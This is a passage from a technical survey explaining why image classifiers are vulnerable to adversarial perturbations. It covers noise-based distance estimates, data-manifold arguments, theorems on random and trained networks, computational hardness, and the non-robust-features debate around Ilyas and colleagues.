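To see how close real networks come to the limit, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10. They estimated that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of a typical image's length. For an ordinary wide residual network, a quarter of the images had one no longer than 0.02%, and for an adversarially trained network, 0.2%. These perturbations are 500 and 50 times smaller than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues warn that the 10% may be too high, since their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative. When they measured changes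 to the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, the gap for the ordinary network was only about fivefold. Even so, geometry alone doesn't explain why these networks are so fragile.

Human vision is further evidence that the two theorems don't guarantee tiny adversarial perturbations for photographs. Both theorems apply to every possible way of labelling images, including a person's, so if they did guarantee such perturbations, the perturbations would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people do resist small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. Tanay and Griffin challenge anyone worried about adversarial examples for humans to generate some, but nobody can compute the input gradient of a person, so researchers have never attacked human vision the way they attack networks.

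### Errors in random noise

Even if geometry doesn't make errors inevitable, it can be used to calculate how far away they should be once a network makes some. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used errors on noisy images, which are easy to count, to calculate this distance in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from an image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation σ. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives

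D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under the noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which noise caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundary was further away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials, which predicts a distance of 0.246. PGD found an image with that label at a distance of 0.189. When any wrong label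 was allowed, it found one labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

The formula assumes a flat boundary when the starting point is a clean image. For noisy images, a related inequality holds for any model. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

If the two kinds of error are linked, reducing one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network better at classifying noisy images, and training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attack. Several published defences that only masked gradients didn't help with noise at all. On MNIST, however, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but did no better on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

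These results make the short distances less surprising, but they don't explain the errors on noisy images. Training on noise doesn't remove these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ up to 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### On and off the data manifold

Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In the example with x and z, this surface is roughly the line z = 0, and the perturbation that flips the label moves the input off it. If all adversarial examples lay off the manifold, they would be a kind of input the network never saw in training, and moving each input back to the manifold would defend against all of them.

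Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. But they also found adversarial examples when they searched only along the manifold, which they approximated with a generative model where they didn't know the true one. Robustness to these on-manifold examples was clearly related to accuracy on new images, and training on them improved that accuracy. This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary error that a large enough test set might contain. The errors Gilmer and colleagues found on the inner sphere were also on-manifold errors.

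Fawzi and colleagues found that the smallest perturbations that changed their ordinary CIFAR-10 network's predictions were 0.02% of an image's length. When the perturbed images had to stay on the manifold of images their generator could produce, the figure was about 0.6%, 30 times as large. Adversarial training increased the unrestricted figure tenfold but the restricted one by only 40%. It therefore helped mostly against perturbations that leave the manifold, as one would expect if it mainly removes the boundary's lean.

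They also proved that the off-manifold errors can be fixed in principle. Suppose a classifier resists perturbations up to length r that stay on the manifold. If it first replaces every input with the closest image the generator can produce, it resists all perturbations up to length r/2. In practice, this requires a generator that covers real photographs and a reliable search for the closest image.

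### How much of image space a class fills

The theorems describe the space of images and the data, while Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the network in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that it assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They argue that this set has so many dimensions that every image is close to it.

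To sample from the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeat two steps: move the pixel values along the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, then clip them to the range from 0 to 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 90%. For CIFAR-10 they collected a million samples. To count dimensions they used the participation ratio

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

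For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for each class, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a standard network's ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, while the ratio for natural images was about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, and its ratio was as high for a line of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

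A simplified model shows why dimension might matter. Replace the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred at a random point in a cube of D dimensions, and choose another random point in the cube. In each coordinate, the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat, nothing reduces this difference. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers part of it. The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

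(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. With D = 3,072 and d = 10, this is about 510. When the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions and semi-axes between 6 and 30, simulation puts it at about 50. (The formula gives only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model shows distance falling as dimension rises, but doesn't bring it down to the scale of real adversarial examples.

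Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the participation ratio tended to be lower and random noise had to move further to reach the set. Starting from natural images gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern. Even in the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250, far above 10. Most samples looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes with ratios of roughly 80 to 140.

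These measurements are linked to robustness, but "dimension" is a questionable name for what they capture. Network outputs are continuous, so any input with more than 90% probability is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also exceed 90%. Strictly speaking, every such set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on where they start. A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, would give an estimate of about 3,063. A ratio of 3,060 therefore suggests that the samples hardly moved before the standard network became confident. That is a striking sign of fragility, but it also means that the high ratio and the short distance are largely the same finding. In a network with gentler slopes, the noise has to move further, so following the gradient is more likely to give the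 samples a common pattern and lower the ratio.

The 90% threshold also affects standard and robust networks differently. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on ordinary images, while robust networks' confidence is typically 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly. For a robust network, the set therefore leaves out many natural images of its own class.

A high ratio does not always go with complete fragility either. One of the 18 networks has a robust accuracy of 43%, although its ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the frog ratio is almost as high as in the network with no robustness. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, found a similarly inconsistent relationship inside small MNIST networks. They measured how quickly the variance of a layer's activity falls from one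 principal direction to the next. A faster fall went with higher accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the relationship changed direction under the fast gradient sign method.

A correlation across 18 networks can't show whether dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training could lower both the slopes and the participation ratio. None of these networks was trained specifically to reduce the ratio. Training a network to do that and then attacking it would be a more direct test.

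## Third explanation: random starting weights and gradient descent favour fragile solutions

Geometry doesn't rule out classifiers far more robust than today's networks, so perhaps they exist and training doesn't find them. Training starts from random weights, and theorists have proved that a network with random weights already has an adversarial example close to almost any input. They have also proved, for simple networks and data, that gradient descent finds a fragile solution even when a robust one fits the training examples equally well.

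### One step on an untrained network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of k units and no training:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ · ψ(wⱼ·x).

Here ψ can be the ReLU, each entry of wⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Because an untrained network's predictions aren't expected to be correct, an adversarial example here is a small change to the input that flips the sign. The input has Euclidean length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. For d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, that length is 55.4.

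1. *Output size.* Each wⱼ·x is a standard normal number, and after the ReLU its average square is 1/2. The random signs make most of the k terms cancel, so f(x) has a standard deviation of √(1/2), or 0.71, whatever the values of k and d.
2. *Gradient size.* The input gradient is (1/√k) Σ aⱼwⱼ over the active units. About half the units are active and each wⱼ has a length of about 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.
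3. *Stability.* A step of length 1 turns the input by at most about 1/55 of a radian. If the step's direction were independent of the weights, this would switch about 0.6% of the units on or off and change the gradient by about 11% of its length.
4. *The flip.* The output therefore falls by about 0.71 per unit of distance. A typical output of 0.71 reaches zero after a step of length 1, which is 1.8% of the input's length, or 1/√d.

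For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a root mean square of 0.5, that is a change of length 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The third step of the proof is the hard one, because the gradient is computed from the same weights and so isn't an independent direction.

A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. If the gradient, of length 0.71, pointed in the same direction as the input, of length 55.4, the output would be 0.71 × 55.4, or about 39. The output is only 0.71 because a random gradient is almost at right angles to the input. The distance to the decision boundary, as a fraction of the input's length, is approximately the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. This is the dot-product argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as a confirmation of it.

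They also ran the attack on random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and units, a step along the gradient flipped the sign in all 10,000 trials. The step needed to flip the sign stayed about the same size as the networks grew wider. Deeper networks had to be larger before every trial succeeded.

### From shrinking layers to convolutions

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first result of this kind for Euclidean distance. An earlier theorem had limited how many pixel values an attacker must change but not by how much, so the altered values could fall outside the valid range. Daniely and Schacham proved that in most random ReLU networks of fixed depth, following the gradient flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof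 assumes that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Unlike the theorems about spheres and cubes, it assumes nothing about the images, so it covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists.

Bubeck and colleagues replaced the many small steps with a single one and allowed the hidden layer to be wide, but their result covers only networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. With at least d³ layers of suitable width, a random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input of a given length, so a small perturbation does not flip its sign. For d = 3,072 that means 29 billion layers, so the exception doesn't matter in practice.

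Their main theorem doesn't cover networks of realistic size either, because the proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ · log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D the largest width and C an unspecified constant. With C = 1, one hidden layer and D = 3,072, this is about 10²¹⁷ units. The condition is surely much stronger than necessary, but for real image sizes the evidence comes from experiments like those of Bubeck and colleagues.

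*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width and allowed almost any activation function, by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient rather than in every direction around the input. The result also covers Gaussian processes, the infinitely wide limit that connects random networks to kernel methods.

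All these networks are fully connected, whereas most image classifiers of the period were convolutional. In 2025, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* covered random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width. The proof considers all the rotated versions of an input. A random first layer treats each version alike, and the network's output is positive on a substantial share of them and negative on another. By concentration of measure, almost every version is therefore close to one with the opposite sign. The geometry is that of the two spheres, but the randomness comes from the weights and the result holds for any fixed image. The proof gives no method for finding the perturbation. The guaranteed distance also depends on the number of channels (values stored at each position). For a colour photograph, which has only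 three, the version of the theorem with explicit constants gives a bound greater than the length of the image vector itself.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) proves that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d can flip the prediction of most convolutional networks with random weights, where d counts every pixel value in the input x. No smaller order of distance is possible in general, because flipping a random linear function requires that much. The theorem covers smooth variants of the ReLU but not the plain ReLU. It also requires the number of channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, and not to rise much from layer to layer. Real image networks fit these conditions poorly from the first layer, which in AlexNet turns 3 channels into 96.

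### Does training preserve the fragility?

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, scaling each image vector to a length of 28. The theory for random networks predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1 from the original image. Most of those that gradient descent found were a few units away.

Other studies found perturbations both longer and shorter than predicted. DeepFool's were about three times as long as predicted on MNIST and 1.7 times on CIFAR-10, and Zou and colleagues' perturbations for AlexNet were about four times as long. But for a quarter of the images in Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a perturbation of 0.02% of the image's length was enough to change the classification. In a random network, the nearest quarter of inputs would lie within about 0.6% of their length from the boundary, so that trained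 network was about 30 times more fragile than an untrained one. These figures don't suggest that a trained network's distances come simply from its starting weights.

Trained networks also do not have to inherit the near-linearity of random ones, a question Bartlett and colleagues left open. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the predicted perturbation is about a third of a brightness step per pixel value. The trained encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured typically deviated from linearity by 10% at or before that distance.

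Adversarial training is stronger evidence that the starting weights alone don't explain the fragility, because it produces a much more robust network from the same kind of random weights.

Random weights can survive training in some directions, however. Each gradient update to a first-layer unit in a fully connected network is a weighted sum of training images. Any part of the unit's weights at right angles to all those images therefore keeps its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. In MNIST, for example, some border pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them receive no gradient. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies data that, like this, occupies only some of the available dimensions. Leftover random weights could cause Tanay and Griffin's leaning boundary even without overfitting.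 They should matter less for CIFAR-10, where 50,000 training images leave few of the 3,072 directions completely unused.

### Small weights, nearby boundaries

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, object that trained networks "are clearly not random" and instead study the networks that training converges to. Their data are m examples in d dimensions, each a vector of length √d labelled +1 or −1. The vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, as random points in high dimensions are. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with a bias (an added constant).

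A robust network exists for these data. It gives each example its own unit, with a threshold high enough that no other example activates it. Flipping the prediction on any example then takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d. No network could do much better, since the examples are only about √(2d) apart. The construction uses as many units as examples, which raises the separate question of how many parameters a network needs to fit data smoothly.

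Gradient descent with very small steps doesn't lead there. Once every training example is on the correct side, the usual loss can still fall if the weights grow. Earlier work had proved that the direction of the weight vector θ then approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i.

In a linear classifier, keeping the weights small also keeps the decision boundary far from the data, and the solution is a support vector machine. In a network with a hidden layer, these two goals can conflict.

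Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d examples, each with a single non-zero entry, √d, in a different position. Half the examples are positive and half are negative. The table compares three networks that fit these data exactly, for d = 3,072. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the function, so the table gives each network's smallest ‖θ‖² under such rescaling.

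| Network | Hidden units | Smallest ‖θ‖² | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a threshold | 3,072 | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One unit per example, no threshold | 3,072 | 111 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, no threshold | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Nearly all of the robust network's ‖θ‖² comes from its thresholds and the outgoing weights that balance them. Without thresholds, every example sits at the point where the units for all the other examples start to respond. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.065% of each of the 1,536 negative ones. Each addition has a tiny effect, but together they cancel the correct score. Pooling a whole class into one unit reduces ‖θ‖² further and brings the boundary even closer to the examples.

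The general theorem covers every stationary point of the minimisation problem, whatever the network's width or starting weights. A single perturbation along Σ yᵢxᵢ, with length on the order of √(d/m), flips the prediction on every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. If there are about d examples, almost exactly at right angles to one another, that length stays constant as d grows, while the distance needed to flip the robust network's predictions grows as √d.

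The theorem applies only if m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two examples. Even if p = 0, that allows only 1,024 examples at CIFAR-10's dimension, and p is large for ordinary photographs because pixel values are never negative. An extension of the theorem counts only the examples with the smallest margin toward this limit. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, about 31,600 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the points were within 10% of the smallest margin, and one short perturbation flipped the predictions for all of those. But the labels were also random, so the networks had learned nothing that could apply to new data.

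The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it should transfer between any two such networks trained on the same examples. This fits the 2013 MNIST experiment, where transfer was nearly complete between networks trained on the same images, but it doesn't explain the weaker transfer to a network trained on different images. For two unrelated sets of random points, the predicted perturbations would be nearly at right angles, so real training sets must share some structure for transfer to occur.

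### Averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) considers data with a simple shared structure, in which each class consists of several clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another. Gradient descent favours networks that generalise almost perfectly to new examples from these clusters, but small adversarial perturbations can still change their predictions, even though robust networks exist.

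Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed training on similar data, with k clusters whose centres are exactly at right angles. Suppose the task is to separate animals from vehicles, and cats, dogs and horses each form a cluster. A robust network would have separate units for each cluster. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small starting weights instead gives each unit roughly an average of all the cluster centres, adding the centres from one class and subtracting those from the other. An attacker can then push an image of a cat slightly away from all the animal centres and towards all the vehicle centres at once. The trained network withstands perturbations of length up to about √(d/k), whereas a robust one withstands them up to about √d.

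Two disjoint training sets drawn from the same clusters have nearly the same centres, so this version does predict transfer between networks trained on different images. However, it predicts only a modest loss of robustness, by a factor of √k for k clusters. Ten clusters would reduce robustness by a factor of about three, and a hundredfold reduction would require 10,000 clusters.

Li and colleagues also studied training the network to predict the cluster instead of the class, then combining the cluster predictions into a class prediction. They proved that, in their setting, this restores robustness to the order of √d without adversarial training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that networks learn averaged features and become more robust when trained with finer labels. These results are the most direct link between the theory and real images, but finer labels can't be enough in general.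 ImageNet classifiers learn a thousand categories, including many separate breeds of dog, and are still easy to fool.

### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

A different training method might avoid these biases, unless robust learning is hard for every efficient method. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons for the failures they saw: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued against the second reason. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, an exhaustive search can find one with a number of examples that grows only as log N. Even 2^d candidates require only on the order of d examples, although the search may take exponential time.

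They then constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle. A simple linear classifier solves it, but not robustly. A modest number of examples contain enough information to identify a classifier that resists large perturbations. The robust signal lies in a randomly chosen subspace, where the two classes are well separated but many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the coordinates) match those of the same normal distribution.

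This means that any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, each known with a small error, needs a number of queries exponential in d to become robust even to small perturbations. Theorists call this kind of learning the statistical query model, and it includes logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. Nearest-neighbour methods fall outside the model, but the researchers expected them to fail too. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. Their new task has a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples themselves, but learning one is computationally hard.

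Both tasks are artificial, and in them an efficient learner can't do meaningfully better than guessing once robustness is required. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10% accuracy. The best defence had a robust accuracy below 50% when Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn wrote in 2018, and the top models on RobustBench now exceed 73%. Those models come from adversarial training, which uses stochastic gradient descent, so weaker methods caused much of the earlier shortfall. Computational hardness could still account for some of the remaining errors, but no one has proved a barrier of this kind for natural images.

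## Fourth explanation: networks use predictive patterns that people do not see

The robust classifiers that training fails to find may also be less accurate. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct labels, so it doesn't discourage the use of faint predictive patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard image datasets contain many such patterns and that networks rely on them. On this view, a network that labels a perturbed image of a dog "cat" has responded correctly to real evidence for "cat", and the label counts as an error only because people judge similarity differently.

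### Useful, robust and non-robust features

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Two averages describe it:

usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful if the first average is positive, meaning that the feature correlates with the label. It is robust if the second average is also positive, meaning that the correlation remains positive under the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on normal images, but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation.

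Suppose an image contains one strong cue and 1,000 weak ones. The strong cue is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each weak cue is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The weak cues are independent within each class. An attacker can change every cue by 0.2.

| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy under attack |
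|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 90% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 90% |
| One weak cue | 54% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 46% |
| Sum of the weak cues | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.1% |

The most accurate classifier uses all the cues, but the weak ones together typically count for nine times as much as the strong one. Once the attacker reverses the weak cues, the strong cue can't outweigh them.

The dot-product arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but here the network gives weight to so many small signals because they raise its accuracy from 90% to 99.9%.

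### When a leaning boundary is more accurate

The same reasoning can explain why a decision boundary leans towards the data. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. If one direction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the weights are 1 and 300. This classifier is right 99.9% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.033 from the centre of each class. A classifier that used only the first direction would be right 84% of the time, and its boundary would be at a distance of 1. The lean therefore prevents nearly all the errors that the second classifier would make, whereas the lean that Tanay and Griffin describe hardly affects accuracy.

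For small ℓ2 budgets, Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training learns the same means but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the budget. With 1/λ = 0.01, the two weights in the example become about 1 and 2.7. The boundary moves out to 0.37, and accuracy falls to 86%. Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

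### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
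2. For each training image x, pick a second training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the second image over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer.
4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal test images.

Because the starting image is random, anything in it that the robust network ignores should have no consistent relation to the new label. The control experiment used the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

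| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network partly robust. This is evidence that neither the architecture nor gradient descent alone causes fragility, since the new network had the same architecture and training method as a fragile one.

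The gain is real but limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured 18.9% robust accuracy at the 0.5 budget with AutoAttack, but only 8.2% without random flips and crops during training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used the larger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy for training on filtered images, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the filtered images still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap.

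### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify normal images.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or as the next class in a fixed order, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Use PGD to perturb the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network gives the target label.
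4. Store the perturbed image with the target as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images, and test it on normal test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A picture that is plainly a dog has the label "frog", and only the perturbation connects it with frogs. Yet the new networks classified many normal images correctly:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
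|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Chance accuracy is harder to judge on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, because 118 of those categories are dog breeds.

The next-class version is the more demanding test because the visible features consistently predict the wrong label. A network that learned what a dog looks like would label the dogs in the normal test set as frogs. The new network gave the next-class label on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the correct label on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the next-class label 65.5% of the time and the correct label 5.8%.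 A network can therefore learn the correct classes from perturbations of this size only if they come from a network that relies on non-robust features.

The experiment also fills a gap in the formal definition. As Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), a feature can meet the definition by adding a useful, robust signal to a useless, fragile one. The leaning boundary x + 100z = 0 from the second explanation is such a case, since x identifies the class and z is irrelevant. An attack would change z and leave x almost alone. A network trained on the relabelled results could learn z, which doesn't help on normal images, or x, which now predicts the wrong class. Neither would produce 43.7% accuracy, so the perturbations must contain something that predicts the label on normal images. (Later work defines features differently, through a kernel that describes how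 a wide network learns.)

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was copying the old one, because every label in the relabelled set is the old network's answer. He showed that a network can learn to read digits from pictures of clothing if a digit classifier supplies the labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must predict the labels of normal images in order to improve accuracy on them, which is their hypothesis. This reply is convincing about the old network's features. But the clothing example suggests that the training images need not contain natural examples of those features, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the perturbations themselves look like.

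### Transfer between architectures

If non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained on different samples of the same data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that fools one network by reversing these features would then fool the others too. This would explain why some perturbations transferred in 2013 even between networks that shared no training images. Transfer between those networks may have been weaker because each also learned patterns specific to its own images.

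Ilyas and colleagues also reasoned that if transfer comes from shared features, a ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the architectures that most easily learn its non-robust features. To test this, they trained five architectures on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on normal test images. They then attacked normally trained networks of the same five architectures with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The architectures with higher accuracy were fooled more often. The pattern also held when they counted only cases where the attacked network gave the attacker's chosen label. They report no correlation coefficient, and with only five architectures, the pattern could reflect some other similarity to the ResNet-50.

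### Leakage and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the targets are random, half of the images labelled "cat" are cats, with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so the feature is weakly correlated with the new label and a network can learn from it.

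In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features from a robust linear model. With random targets, the classifier labelled 23.5% of the normal test images correctly, so leakage explains part of the full network's 63.3% accuracy. More complex robust features might explain more. With next-class targets, the classifier's accuracy was 6.8%, below chance, because robust features in that dataset predict the wrong class and small perturbations can't reverse them. Goh concluded that the next-class result is more reliable than the random-target result.

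Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also succeed without using features that other networks share. The method takes an ensemble of ten other networks fᵢ and perturbs the image to minimise

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class t, while the second keeps the other networks' predictions at the correct class y. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a new network and repeated the next-class experiment with them. The last two columns of the table show how a network trained on the relabelled images classified normal test images.

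| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels | Next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So some adversarial examples within the same budget exploit predictive features, while others exploit only the network's own quirks, or bugs. PGD tends to find the first kind because the gradient towards "frog" partly follows patterns that frogs really have.

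Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile features. Every image is almost entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting wrong labels requires the network's output to change steeply between similar images, as it does in kernel machines.

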